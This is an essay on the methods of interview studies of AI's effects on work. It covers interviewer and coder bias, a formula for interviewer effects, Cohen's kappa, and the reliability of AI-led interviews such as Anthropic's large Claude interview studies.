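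Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression on the interviewer. In a 1946 study of antisemitism that NORC summarises, Robinson and Rohde compared matched groups of New Yorkers who had different interviewers. People expressed less prejudice to interviewers who looked Jewish, and less still when those interviewers also introduced themselves with Jewish-sounding names. The largest difference was 18.5 points.

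Social desirability could make interviews exaggerate or hide the non-wage value of work, depending on who is asking. A translator might describe her work as a calling to a lecturer in translation studies but tell her brother-in-law that it's only a job. This makes it harder to guess which answer people think will sound good when the subject is work than when it is prejudice.

The interviewer's influence makes it harder to conclude that interviews reveal losses that surveys overlook. If interviewed translators talk about their craft more than translators who fill in a form, they may have needed a patient listener to put the loss into words, or they may have been saying what they thought the interviewer admired. Researchers could test these explanations by randomly assigning translators to interviewers from different backgrounds, such as a lecturer and a former agency manager. If the loss comes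 up equally often with both, flattery is a less likely explanation.

### Fear that the employer will hear

A worker who thinks her manager might read the results has reason to be cautious about what she says. Researchers usually promise confidentiality, but she may not believe them if her employer arranged the interview.

*AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised* (2020) is an interview study of how a financial technology company develops AI. The researchers worried that people would be careful about saying anything risky while being recorded, so they assured participants that the recordings would not be published and that the corporate communication department would approve all the results before publication. The approval protects someone who fears embarrassing the company by accident, but it would do little for someone who wanted to complain about the company. Perhaps few participants had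 complaints to hold back, since the study was about how teams build AI systems. In a study of AI displacement, the same arrangement would give the employer a chance to remove the findings it liked least.

To limit the employer's influence on the findings, researchers can recruit some workers without its help and let it see the results only when everyone else does. The evidence for this approach is mostly indirect. For example, a physician assistant told outside researchers how she got round her hospital's ChatGPT ban.

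### Telling people what the study is about

Participants start forming their answers before the first question. Mao and Zheng's questionnaire for translators had "professional identity" in its title, so anyone who opened it knew what the researchers were interested in. The title could prompt translators to think about their work in those terms for the first time, or lead those who found the subject pretentious to close the page.

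A neutral description of the study, such as "a study of how translators' work is changing", avoids both problems and is still true. Researchers can explain their particular interest at the end, when it can no longer affect the answers, and let people withdraw. Starting the interview with a neutral question helps in the same way. The evidence for this is mainly from survey experiments, such as Schuman and Presser's, in which earlier questions strongly affected later answers. A researcher could test it directly by sending half the invitations with the neutral description and half with one that mentions identity, then comparing how often identity comes up.

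Interviewers who know a study's purpose do not always distort its findings. In 1942, Udow gave 22 trained NORC interviewers false information about who was paying for a market research survey, to see whether they would collect more answers that favoured the supposed sponsor. In 22 of 24 tests, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. But those interviewers were reading out fixed questions, and a semi-structured interview gives interviewers much more room to influence the answers.

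### Which remarks get a follow-up

Interviewers can influence the findings by choosing which topics to follow up, even if every question they ask is neutral. If a translator mentions her rates, her deadlines and the phone calls that stopped, an interviewer interested in identity will probably ask about the phone calls. The transcript will then contain much more about recognition than about rates.

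The best evidence that interviewers shape findings comes from a 1949 survey in Denver, which Feldman, Hyman and Hart later analysed. The researchers divided the city into five similar areas with nine interviewers each, and gave every interviewer a random share of the 270 people sampled in that area, so that each questioned a similar group. The choice of interviewer made no detectable difference on closed questions, apart from those that called for the interviewer's own judgment, but it did on four open questions. In one area, the average number of separate answers per person ranged from 0.8 for one interviewer to 2.6 for another.

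One of the open questions was about choosing a neighbourhood. Interviewers who thought the kind of neighbours mattered a great deal tended to report more people giving neighbours as their main reason. They may have probed that answer more, or recorded it as the main reason when people gave several. A researcher who believes that work is central to who people are could easily do the same with workers' answers about identity.

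The Denver result is a problem for the comparison between polls and interviews. Open questions bring out concerns that a list leaves out, but they also give the interviewer more influence over which concerns come up. More recently, Stefkovics and Ligeti, in *What types of survey questions are prone to interviewer effects?*, compared 1,004 questions from ten rounds of the European Social Survey in 28 countries. Interviewers affected the answers more when a question was about attitudes than about facts, and more when it came late in the questionnaire. Semi-structured interviews about AI consist largely of questions about feelings, and the most important ones come late.

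Making every interviewer read from a script would reduce these differences, but it would also prevent interviewers from explaining their questions. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) note in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* that several studies have found answers to complex questions less biased when interviewers may explain what a question means. Someone who asks whether post-editing counts as "losing work", for example, needs an answer. A better remedy is to let interviewers probe freely but give them a rule, such as asking one follow-up question about each difficulty the person mentions before returning to any of them.

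### Thirty interviews that count as sixteen

Survey researchers measure interviewer effects by how similar the answers collected by the same interviewer are. They call this correlation ρ (rho). If it makes no difference who asks, ρ is 0. If the answers depended entirely on the interviewer, it would be 1. When each interviewer holds m interviews, the variance of an average, or of a percentage, is larger than it would otherwise be by a factor of

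1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose three people interview 30 translators, ten each, and ρ, the correlation between answers given to the same interviewer, is 0.10. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.10 = 1.9, so the 30 interviews carry about as much information as 16 independent ones (30 / 1.9). If 12 of the 30 translators describe a loss of professional identity, the plausible range for all translators widens from about 25–58% to about 20–64%, even with perfect random sampling.

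| Interviewers | Interviews each | Worth, if ρ = 0.03 | Worth, if ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 5 | 27 | 21 |
| 3 | 10 | 24 | 16 |
| 1 | 30 | 16 | 8 |

Extra interviews by the same person soon add very little information. If ρ, the correlation between answers collected by the same interviewer, is 0.10, 100 interviews by one person provide about as much information as nine independent interviews, and further interviews by that person could never raise the total above ten. Adding a second interviewer would help more than collecting another 70 transcripts.

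The value of 0.10 is an assumption, and it is high for an ordinary survey. *The anchoring method*, an article published by Statistics Canada, gives 0.03 as typical. At 0.03, the variance doubles if each interviewer questions 35 people. Groves and Magilavy found averages between 0.002 and 0.02 in nine American telephone surveys, where interviewers read scripts and supervisors could listen in. Interviewer effects can be larger in face-to-face surveys of sensitive subjects, and one on fear of crime had a typical factor of 2.0, mostly because of the interviewers. These surveys were all structured. Interviewers have more influence when questions are open or ask about attitudes, so ρ is probably higher than 0.03 in a semi-structured interview about AI, but how much higher is a guess.

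The formula also applies to Katz's result. His 18-point gap was 6.8 times its standard error, the usual measure of how much a result varies by chance, but that calculation ignored the similarity of answers within each interviewer's batch. His 20 interviewers averaged 60 interviews each, so with ρ at 0.03 the variance would be 2.8 times as large and the gap would equal about four standard errors. With ρ at 0.10, the gap would equal 2.6 standard errors. The difference between the two groups therefore probably wasn't just due to which individuals Katz happened to hire.

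Estimating ρ requires researchers to assign people to interviewers at random. If one interviewer works during the day and mostly meets people without jobs, their answers will resemble each other even if she has no influence on them. Interviewers also differ in whom they persuade to take part. *Explaining Interviewer Effects* (West and Blom, 2017) reviews research on how interviewers affect recruitment and data processing as well as answers. *How Much of Interviewer Variance Is Really Nonresponse Error Variance?* describes a survey of people in divorce records, where researchers could check answers against the records and so separate interviewers' effects on the answers from differences in who had agreed to take part.

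Measuring interviewer effects also takes many interviewers. Groves and Magilavy, in *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* (1986), found that estimates of the effect (ρ) were unstable even with 30 to 40 interviewers. Using three interviewers in an interview study can reduce the effect of any one person, but it isn't enough to measure interviewer effects with any precision.

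### When one person does all the interviews

When one person conducts every interview, researchers can't estimate her effect on the answers. If her manner leads translators to talk more about craft, all 30 transcripts shift in the same direction. The average then reflects both what translators think and what she brings out, and researchers can't use the data to separate the two. Consistent transcripts don't rule out her influence, because an interviewer who always steers people the same way would produce those too.

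Anthropologists saw how much findings can depend on the researcher when two of them studied the same Mexican village, Tepoztlán. Robert Redfield described it as contented and cooperative. Oscar Lewis later found a "pervading quality of fear, envy, and distrust". The village may have changed in between, but Lewis attributed much of the difference to Redfield's light treatment of subjects such as violence, poverty and political splits. The sociologist Robert Merton, quoted by NORC, explained that such discoveries are rare because a scholar who works alone seldom has a colleague who happens to collect the same material, so he doesn't have to check whether someone else would have found the same thing.

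A more controlled comparison comes from the Second World War, when two British air force psychiatrists each interviewed an equivalent half of about 1,350 pilots, for 45 minutes per pilot. They agreed very closely on how prone the pilots were to break down. But among pilots in training, one found morbid fears or anxiety in 23% and the other in 39%. Taken at face value, that gap corresponds to a ρ of about 0.06, although an estimate based on two interviewers is very rough. Two interviewers could likewise agree that most translators are unhappy about AI but disagree about whether they feel humiliated.

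Knowing that a lone interviewer worries about AI would not tell a reader which way her results lean, or by how much, so the reader could not correct for her influence. In 1940, Blankenship had three professional interviewers fill in a questionnaire and then each put it to 300 people in Irvington, New Jersey. The interviewers' results differed reliably on seven of 31 possible answers. The interviewer who held an opinion found more people who shared it in only three of those seven cases.

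Using several interviewers is the best-supported remedy, since the arithmetic holds whatever causes the interviewer effect. But it only reduces the effect of differences between interviewers. Three doctoral students with the same supervisor, interview guide and reading list may share a bias, which ρ would not measure. Katz's study suggests choosing interviewers who differ in the characteristic likely to affect the answers, so a study of translators might train a working translator to do some of the interviews.

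### What gets written down

Interviewers who take notes instead of recording, as Bewley did, can lose a lot of what people say. NORC describes Covner's comparison of counsellors' written reports with sound recordings of the same sessions. The counsellors knew about the recordings and wrote their reports straight afterwards, yet they left out a great deal and changed the order of what people had said. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of their own sessions were as surprised as if they had not been there.

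This is good evidence for recording interviews whenever the participant allows it. Notes that change the order of remarks are a particular problem for a study of what people raise unprompted, because a remark that came after a question can appear before it. Recording may make some people less candid, but it gives researchers an exact account of what was said.

Expectations about a speaker can affect how people interpret a recorded answer. Smith and Hyman (1950) tested this in an experiment that NORC also summarises. A professional actor recorded two interviews about foreign policy, one as a prejudiced man who wanted America to keep out of other countries' affairs and one as a thoughtful man who wanted it involved. Both recordings included the same lukewarm answer about spending on European recovery. Judges who read the answer by itself took it to mean that the spending was about right. Then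 117 people listened to the interviews and coded the answers as they went. Of these listeners, 53% coded the answer as "too much" when it came from the isolationist, compared with 9% when it came from the other man.

The listeners used the rest of the interview to make sense of an unclear remark, as careful readers are supposed to do. But this means that once an analyst has decided that a translator is grieving for her craft, the analyst will tend to interpret her ambiguous remarks as grief.

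### How identity theory can find identity

Analysts also bring expectations from the theory they work with. The invented translator, for example, says of her agency, "They used to ring me about things like that." An analyst who studies professional identity could code this as a threat to identity, because the agency no longer treats her as an expert. Someone studying dignity might code it as lost respect. A labour economist could code it as lost bargaining power, since an agency that doesn't need her advice can pay her less. All three labels fit, and each analyst will probably report the one their theory led them to expect.

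A theory can help an analyst notice something that other readers would miss, but relying on it becomes a fault when every possible answer supports it. If an analyst treats a worker's complaints about AI as signs of a threat to her identity, and treats another worker's description of AI as "just another tool" as a defense against that threat, then no interview could count against the idea that AI threatens identity. Schmitt and colleagues' reading of the American engineers comes close to this. To avoid it, they would have needed to describe how an engineer who wasn't threatened would talk.

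To avoid seeing only what supports their explanation, analysts can write down what would count against it before they read the transcripts, and then look for that evidence. If the explanation is about identity, the evidence against it might be a translator who says that only the money bothers her, and repeats this when the interviewer asks about the rest of the job. Analysts can also give some transcripts to a colleague who prefers a different theory.

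Some evidence suggests that people with opposite views can read the same text alike. During Prohibition, the American sociologist Samuel Stouffer collected written accounts of people's experiences with alcohol and their feelings about the liquor laws. Four judges rated how favourable each writer was to Prohibition. *Experimental Comparison of a Statistical and a Case History Technique* reports a reliability of 0.96 out of 1 for their combined ratings. If that figure covers all four judges, the ratings of any two would correlate at about 0.86. Stouffer then gave 99 of the accounts to the head of the Illinois Anti-Saloon League and to the secretary of an association that opposed Prohibition. To his surprise, the two men agreed almost as closely as the judges had.

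A reader's politics need not decide what he finds. But the two campaigners had an easier task than someone coding interviews about AI. They placed each writer on a single scale from for to against, which both understood the same way. It is harder to decide whether a remark about phone calls is about identity, dignity or money, and Stouffer's result doesn't show that rival theorists would agree about it.

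### Measuring agreement between coders

When two people code the same transcripts, the simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of passages they label the same way. Suppose they read 100 passages. Coder A marks 30 as being about dignity, and coder B marks 25, including 20 that A also marked.

| | B marks dignity | B doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks dignity | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A doesn't | 5 | 65 | 70 |
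| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 65 = 85 passages, or 85%. But two people who marked passages blindly would also agree on many, because most passages get no mark. Coder A marks 30% and coder B marks 25%, so by chance they would both mark 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% and both leave out 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%, which makes 60%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders achieved:

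kappa = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.63

A kappa of 0 means the analysts agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agreed on everything. Researchers often treat values above about 0.6 as substantial agreement, but that threshold is a convention.

The correction matters most for rare themes. Suppose A had marked ten passages and B nine, with only two in common. They would still agree on 85 of the 100, the two they both marked and the 83 they both left out, but kappa would be 0.13. Reporting only "85% agreement" would hide how rarely the coders recognised the same passage as being about dignity.

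Even with the better kappa of 0.63, the number of passages about dignity is 20 if both coders have to agree and 35 if either one is enough. Researchers who report how often dignity came up should also report which rule they used.

High agreement between coders also doesn't prove that they chose the right label. More than half of Smith and Hyman's listeners gave the isolationist's answer the same wrong label because they shared an idea of what such a man would think. Two coders trained on the same list of labels, or two runs of a language model, can agree closely and make the same mistake.

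### Braun and Clarke's objection

Braun and Clarke, who also doubt the idea of saturation, argue that agreement is the wrong test for interpretive work. In their view, an analyst develops themes by bringing what she knows to what the person said, rather than finding them already present in the transcript. An analyst who is a former translator may understand that "a quick tidy" is an insult, and a colleague who codes the phrase as a remark about workload hasn't shown that she is wrong. Making the two agree could mean dropping the better reading.

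They also suspect that agreement mostly reflects training. Coders who practise together until they reach a good kappa have learned to apply labels in the same way, which is easiest when the labels are simple. They will agree on "mentions pay" but probably not on "feels that her judgment no longer counts". A team that aims for a high kappa may therefore miss the kind of loss it chose interviews to study.

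Many interview studies count and compare answers as well as interpret them. "Twelve of 20 translators described a loss of dignity" is a measurement, and if another careful reader would have counted six, the number reflects the analyst more than the translators. A rich interpretation can also be wrong. An analyst who used to be a translator may hear an insult in an interviewee's account because agencies insulted her. A colleague who disagrees gives her a reason to recheck what the interviewee said next.

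Whether a study needs a second coder depends on what it claims. An account of how one veteran loan consultant made sense of his demotion needs quotations and a good argument, and kappa, a measure of agreement between coders, would add little. A count, or a comparison between junior and senior staff, needs a second coder who doesn't know what the first one hopes to find. Studies that do both could reasonably have two people code some of the transcripts separately, report the kappa, and publish a few of the passages they disagreed about. Readers could then see whether the coders had been careless or had understood the same sentence in two reasonable ways.

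### Letting readers check

Most of these remedies depend on researchers' good faith, because readers normally see only the quotations that made it into the paper. Researchers can say they looked for contrary cases, such as translators who didn't mind post-editing, whether they searched hard or not at all. The logic behind searching is strong, since a single newcomer who was proud of the job was enough to overturn a simple story about the German bank. It is harder to say whether searching makes findings more accurate in practice, because that depends on how determined the search was.

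The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn, whom NORC quotes, complained in 1945 that in his field "few interviews are printed and almost none in their entirety". He also thought that anthropologists should tell readers about themselves, since two accounts of the same tribe might differ only because different people had asked the questions.

Some researchers now report who conducted their interviews and how the interviewers were connected to participants. *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles* (2025), which includes interviews about access to research, follows a numbered checklist. It identifies the two interviewers, states that neither knew any participant beforehand, and describes what participants learned about them. This doesn't remove any bias, but it helps readers judge whether participants were talking to, for example, a friend or their boss.

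Publishing whole transcripts would allow much better checks, because another researcher could code them with a different theory or look for contrary cases. But this is often impossible in studies of AI at work. The hospital study by Ehsan and colleagues included only seven dosimetrists, and their managers could probably recognise each of them from a page or two. People who knew their words would be published might also say less, again for fear of their employer. Letting an outside researcher read the transcripts under a promise of confidentiality avoids most of these problems, though few people are paid for the time it takes.

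The interview guide carries no such risk, so researchers can publish it in full, along with any changes they made partway through the study. They can also add a line above each important quotation giving the interviewer's question. This would show, for example, whether the architect in India or her interviewer first used the word "identity".

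## Interviews conducted by AI

In an AI-led interview, a language model asks the questions and chooses the follow-ups. It can conduct thousands of interviews in a week and keep an exact record of each one. This saves researchers the time of interviewing each person themselves, but the model's tendencies may affect every interview. The largest studies so far come from Anthropic, which uses its own AI to interview people about AI.

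### How Anthropic Interviewer works

Anthropic (2025) introduced its tool, Anthropic Interviewer, in December 2025. It runs on the company's model Claude.

Researchers first give Claude instructions that include their research goal, good interviewing practice and their hypotheses about the people they want to interview. Claude drafts the questions and the order of the conversation, and the researchers edit the draft. A human interviewer usually knows the hypotheses too, but here the hypotheses help shape the plan for every interview in the study.

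Claude then interviews each person in a typed chat of 10 to 15 minutes. It follows the plan but adapts its follow-up questions to the person's answers. The chats are short compared with the 60 to 90 minutes that Nayak and colleagues spent with each older worker in India, and people type more slowly than they talk.

After the interviews, a researcher works with Claude to answer the research questions and pick out quotations. A separate AI tool groups the transcripts by theme and counts how many people raised each one.

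### What 1,250 professionals told Claude

Anthropic tried the tool on 1,250 people, of whom 1,000 came from a wide range of occupations, 125 did creative work and 125 were scientists. It recruited them through platforms that pay people for small online tasks, though all of them had another main job.

In the general sample, 55% expressed anxiety about AI's effect on their future, and 41% said they felt secure and thought human skills were irreplaceable. Most of the anxious people had some plan. A quarter of them avoided using AI for certain tasks, as one educator did with lesson plans, and another quarter had taken on new responsibilities or more specialised work. An interpreter who expected AI to replace most interpreters was "already preparing for a career switch". A study that recruited through employers a year later could easily miss this interpreter, who may have left the profession by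 then.

Some people described displacement that had already happened. A voice actor said that parts of the trade, such as industrial voice work, had "essentially died". A creative director admitted that a product photographer who used to charge $2,000 a day was no longer getting the business.

The most unusual result is how often workers brought up other people's opinions of their AI use. In the general sample, 69% mentioned the stigma of using AI at work, and 70% of the creative workers mentioned trying to manage their peers' judgment. A fact-checker said, "A colleague recently said they hate AI and I just said nothing." A musician began "I hate to admit it" before saying that a software plugin had most of the control. Nobody quoted in the seven interview studies compared earlier came as close to expressing shame about using AI.

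People may find it easier to admit such things to a machine. But Claude may also have asked them what their colleagues thought, in which case the 69% is closer to the share of people who report this when asked than the share who bring it up themselves. Readers can check whether Claude asked, because Anthropic published the transcripts with the participants' consent, which few interview studies do. However, Wen and Li (2026) report in *AgentDoxx* that researchers have linked some of the transcripts to named people, which limits the confidentiality anyone can promise.

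### What 80,508 Claude users raised

For one week in the same month, Anthropic invited Claude users to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic published the results in March 2026 as *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

Claude first asked about hopes: "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" It then asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and only afterwards whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value".

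People raised 2.3 concerns on average. The most common were unreliable answers (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%), and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Concern about jobs predicted a person's overall attitude to AI better than any other concern, so it probably matters more than its rank suggests.

Another 11.7%, or about 9,400 people, raised meaning and creativity. Someone in Colombia wrote, "I used to be recognized as an excellent writer in Spanish", and asked why anyone would now take the time. This person had lost recognition for a skill, much like the invented translator. The answer also shows that people will tell a machine about such a loss without choosing it from a list. Fewer people gave similar answers to Pew's open-ended question. But Anthropic asked about "what you value", which may have prompted people to think about meaning, and its category combines a loss of purpose in life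 with harm to creative work. A novelist who worries only about sales could be counted in it, so the category doesn't show how many people feared for their professional identity or dignity.

Many people began their interviews by talking about productivity, but when Claude followed up by asking what their vision would make possible, they talked about their lives outside work. One office worker in Colombia said AI had left them time to cook with their mother. The follow-up question may have brought out what people cared about most. It may also have encouraged them to look for a reason beyond work, since "to do my job well" sounds like an incomplete answer to it.

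A large sample helps most with studying rare experiences. Anthropic found that 18% of people discussed economic displacement as a harm at some point in the interview. 14% expected it, and 4% had seen it first-hand, in their own lives or around them. That 4% is about 3,200 people, far more than any of the studies by human interviewers reached. But if one person in 2,700 is a translator, as in the earlier illustration, the roughly 23,000 North Americans in the study would include only eight or nine translators, unless translators use Claude more than most people do.

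### The same company's closed poll

Anthropic polled nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025, at almost the same time as the interviews. In the interviews, 24.6% of North Americans raised jobs and the economy, while 64% of Americans in the poll were worried about job loss.

Part of the gap comes from who uses Claude. Among Americans who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried, and comparing the interviews with that group cuts the gap from 39 points to 29. If 54% of the North American interviewees were also worried, about 46% of the worried ones (24.6 / 54) brought it up.

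Job loss is not unusual in this respect. Two other concerns appear in similar form in both studies.

| Concern | Raised it in an interview (worldwide) | Worried about it in the poll (US) | Poll figure divided by interview figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 22.3% | 64% | 2.9 |
| Losing the ability to think for oneself | 16.3% | 56% | 3.4 |
| Misinformation | 13.6% | 52% | 3.8 |

The poll figures are about three or four times as high as the interview figures, but the order is the same. Closed questions did better here than in Pew's surveys, where the order changed with the form of the question. If offering a list raised the figure for meaning and creativity by the same factor, a poll that included this item would find between 34% and 45% of people worried about it, though that is only a rough guess.

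The comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the form of the question, for three reasons.

The interviewees all had Claude accounts and had agreed to let Claude interview them, while the poll's daily AI users may have used any tool.

The questions also differed in content. The poll asked people how worried they were about job loss, while the interview asked about developments that would conflict with a vision the person had just described. Someone who had wished for a better assistant would naturally complain about unreliable answers, even if they were also afraid of losing their job.

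The poll and the interviews also differed in how concern was counted. Poll respondents counted as concerned if they were at least "somewhat worried". For the interviews, Claude had to find the concern in what the person wrote, and the category included inequality and stagnant wages as well as job loss. Anthropic excluded interviewees who didn't answer the question about concerns from the total, but included poll respondents who skipped a question or answered "don't know". The broad category and the treatment of missing answers both make the gap between the poll and the interviews look smaller.

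The poll's list of 20 harms probably accounts for much of the difference, since Pew and earlier experiments found the same pattern. Anthropic could measure the effect by showing interviewees the list at the end of the conversation and counting how many tick job loss without having mentioned it earlier.

### Whether a model's probes bring out more

Economists have tested AI-led interviews on other subjects. In *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI*, Chopra and Haaland (2023) used GPT-4, now a very old model, to ask 381 Americans why they didn't own shares. The interviews were typed chats of about half an hour, held in August and September 2023.

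As Chopra and Haaland explain, the researcher gives the system a list of topics and a number of probes for each. One copy of the model checks that an answer fits the conversation, another summarises what the person has said, a third writes the probes, and a fourth introduces the next topic once the probes run out. This makes the probing more uniform than a human team could manage, but the system moves on after the set number of probes even if the person has just said something important.

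People's first answers differed from their later ones. The belief that investing means studying the market and picking good shares consistently emerged later in the interviews. This is some of the best evidence that a single open question can miss beliefs that emerge in a conversation. Once the researchers knew about the belief, they could measure it with a closed question, and they did so in a separate survey of 1,000 people. They also followed up with 266 of the interviewees, and what people had said in the interviews predicted their financial choices eight months later.

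In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) asked 466 Americans what made their lives meaningful, a question closer to the subject of work. They randomly assigned people to answer in an AI-led interview or in empty text boxes. The interviewer was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, instructed to ask for concrete examples and never suggest an answer. People wrote an average of 460 words in the interviews and 190 in the text boxes. Two sociology students compared 20 pairs of responses and found the interview more informative in 75% of their judgments and the text boxes more informative in 2.5%.

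Work came up as a major source of meaning in 31% of the interviews and 22% of the text-box answers. Participants were randomly assigned to one or the other, so this is better evidence than the comparison between Anthropic's interviews and its poll. It suggests that probing reveals some non-wage value of work that a text box misses. But the difference could plausibly be from 1 to 17 points, and the model was also instructed to explore "different dimensions of life", which may have led some people towards work. If the two groups were alike, the text boxes also picked up most of the people who valued work in this way.

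Geiecke and Jaravel also used AI-led interviews to write a closed survey. They asked 800 Americans about the Trump administration's policies, turned the reasons people gave into lists of arguments, and showed the lists to new respondents. About 80% said the survey covered all their major reasons, and nobody said it missed all of them, though Schuman and Presser found that people tend to accept the options in front of them. Researchers could build a list of workers' losses in the same way.

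### How the models compare with human interviewers

Geiecke and Jaravel had sociology students grade transcripts from four kinds of interview on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant as good as an average human expert could have done. The students graded each transcript against what an expert could have done by text chat and against what an expert could have done face to face.

| Interviewer | Grade against an expert using text chat | Grade against an expert face to face |
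|---|---|---|
| AI, by voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| AI, by text | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Human, by text | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades, so a gap of less than about 0.8 points could easily be chance. Still, human interviewers did much worse by text than face to face, which suggests that replacing speech with text may harm an interview more than replacing the human with an AI. Anthropic Interviewer is an AI that interviews by text, so it makes both changes. The grades don't measure what tone of voice adds, because the graders only read transcripts.

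Direct comparisons of AI and human interviewers have been small. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned university students to a typed chat with either an AI or a human who had some interviewing experience but was not an expert. They analysed 41 interviews. The students described a time when they needed help with their studies and got it, and another when they needed help but didn't ask for it. Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide.

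The AI asked more than twice as many questions in about the same time and drew out roughly 65% more text. Its interviews were not clearly more or less specific than those done by humans. *AInterviewer* (2026), a paper on the software used in this experiment, gives average specificity scores of 3.8 out of 5 for the human interviewers and 3.5 for the AI. With so few interviews, Guven and colleagues could not rule out a difference of up to three quarters of a point. A difference that large would matter to a researcher who wants details like the story of the leaflet rather than just "clients respect us less".

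On the first day, the AI also repeated questions and once produced long unrelated passages. The researchers discarded all four of that day's AI interviews and fixed the system. They had chosen a small model that could run on their own computers, which kept transcripts away from an outside company. Current models are far more capable than this one or the two the economists used, so all these tests probably understate how well an AI can now conduct an interview.

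None of these studies directly tests whether people disclose more to a machine. After the interviews about meaning in life, 43% said they would prefer an AI next time, 19% preferred a human and the rest didn't mind. Some said they could be honest without feeling judged, while one complained that "it felt like an interrogation". But these people had all agreed to the interview and finished it. In the experiment by Guven and colleagues, only people talking to the AI skipped questions. They may have felt free to refuse, which is good for them but leaves the researcher with missing answers.

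*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI interviewers that use speech, recommends them for sensitive topics on which people might want to impress a human interviewer. It also recommends them for studies that need only simple follow-up questions and in which emotion isn't central. Losing a profession is a sensitive topic, but interviews about it need careful follow-up questions and are often emotional.

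Researchers who specialise in interviews, writing in Social Science Space (2026), ask whether a model without lived experience can connect with people well enough to understand them. A person can still understand the transcript later, but the interviewer has to notice during the interview that "a quick tidy" might be an insult and ask about it. A former translator would probably notice, and researchers could test whether a model does by planting such remarks in practice interviews.

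### When a model does the coding

Anthropic had Claude label its 80,508 transcripts because there were too many for people to read carefully. Geiecke and Jaravel tested this kind of labeling on 38 of their interviews about meaning in life. Two research assistants and a model each marked which of twelve activities, such as work or parenting, gave a person's life meaning. The assistants' labels correlated at 0.75 with each other, and the model's correlated at 0.63 on average with theirs. The model's labeling was therefore somewhat less reliable than a second human's would have been, although newer models may do better.

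Labelling errors matter most for rare themes. Suppose a model correctly labels 80% of the interviews in which people discuss meaning and creativity, but also wrongly labels 5% of the others. If it finds the theme in 11.7% of all interviews, the true share is about 9%, and nearly four in ten of the interviews it labelled don't belong. More interviews would not correct this error, but having people code a few hundred randomly chosen transcripts would show how large it is.

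The results also depend on how much of the interview is counted. Claude found concern about unreliability in 26.7% of answers to the question about concerns, but in 37% of interviews when it looked for the problem throughout the conversation.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) relies even more on coding the responses. Claude inferred people's occupations from passing remarks and could determine the career stage of only about half of them. Early-career workers expressed more concern about displacement than senior ones, but anyone who didn't mention displacement was counted as having no concern about it. Anthropic recommends confirming the findings with direct survey questions.

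### One interviewer, 80,508 times

An AI-led study can easily include enough people to find a concern that only 2% of them have, and everyone gets an interviewer with the same instructions. But a model with one set of instructions is in effect one interviewer, so it has the same weakness as a researcher who does every interview herself.

By the formula for interviewer effects, if answers to the same interviewer have a correlation of 0.03, a typical value for ordinary surveys, 80,508 interviews by one interviewer would estimate the true share about as precisely as 33 independent ones. Even at 0.002, the lowest average in the American telephone surveys, they would be equivalent to only about 500. Nobody knows the right value for Claude. Comparisons between groups are less affected, because a habit that affects both groups equally cancels out, but it may not cancel out between regions if Claude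 probes differently in Japanese and in Spanish.

The interviewer's effect on answers is cheaper to correct for when the interviewer is an AI. Researchers could randomly assign participants to models from several companies, vary the wording of each model's instructions, and measure how much the answers differ. Models trained on similar text may still affect answers in similar ways, so a human should interview some of the participants.

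More interviews also don't make up for the people who never take part. Translators who have given up on AI, or who refuse to use it because it took their work, are unlikely to have a Claude account. Anthropic's own poll suggests that leaving out such people makes workers seem less worried about job loss than they are, since people who didn't use AI were more worried about it than people who used AI daily at work. In April, Anthropic (2026) began monthly interviews about work with a small, randomly chosen group of Claude users. Inviting people at random is better than inviting everyone and interviewing whoever accepts, and these interviews ask directly about changes in people's jobs, but they still leave out everyone who doesn't use Claude.

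Asking people about their hopes first may have put them in a cheerful mood or left them with less energy for the question about concerns. Anthropic could ask half of the participants about concerns first and compare the results.

It is harder to remove the effect of having an AI company ask about AI. A translator may soften her criticism of AI because Claude has been polite to her, or exaggerate it because she hopes the company will read it. If she knows that Anthropic uses the December interviews to improve its models, she may choose not to explain exactly how she spots a mistake in a patient leaflet. A university could run the same interviews with its own model, as Guven and colleagues did, and promise that nobody would use the answers to train a model. She might still hold back simply because she knew she was talking to a machine.

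## Whether workers' accounts match what they do and what happens to them

A worker can be honest with an interviewer and still be wrong about her own job. A translator might say that she uses AI only to check terminology, even though most of her texts now begin as machine drafts. She might also be wrong about whether she will lose her work. To check her account, a researcher needs another source, such as usage logs, payroll records or observation of her at work.

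### People who say one thing and do another

The sociologists Jerolmack and Khan (2014) criticise interviews in *Talk Is Cheap*, arguing that what people say is often a poor guide to what they do. They call inferring behaviour from talk without checking it the "attitudinal fallacy".

Their best-known example dates from the 1930s, when Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. In 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, only one business turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere asked the same businesses whether they would accept a Chinese guest, and only one said yes. In a more recent study, Pager and Quillian asked employers how likely they were to hire a black ex-offender described in a survey. The answers implied that 61.7% would call such an applicant back, but when men like this applied, 14.7% of employers called them back.

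LaPiere's businesses behaved better than they said they would, while the employers behaved worse, so a researcher can't correct for the mismatch by adjusting everyone's answers by the same amount.

Both examples involve people predicting how they would treat a stranger, which may be harder than describing one's own job. But people also misreport their routines. Americans say they go to church about twice as often as they do, and factory workers in a 1950s study exaggerated how often they went to union meetings. A programmer who says he checks all the code AI writes may also be describing what he intends to do.

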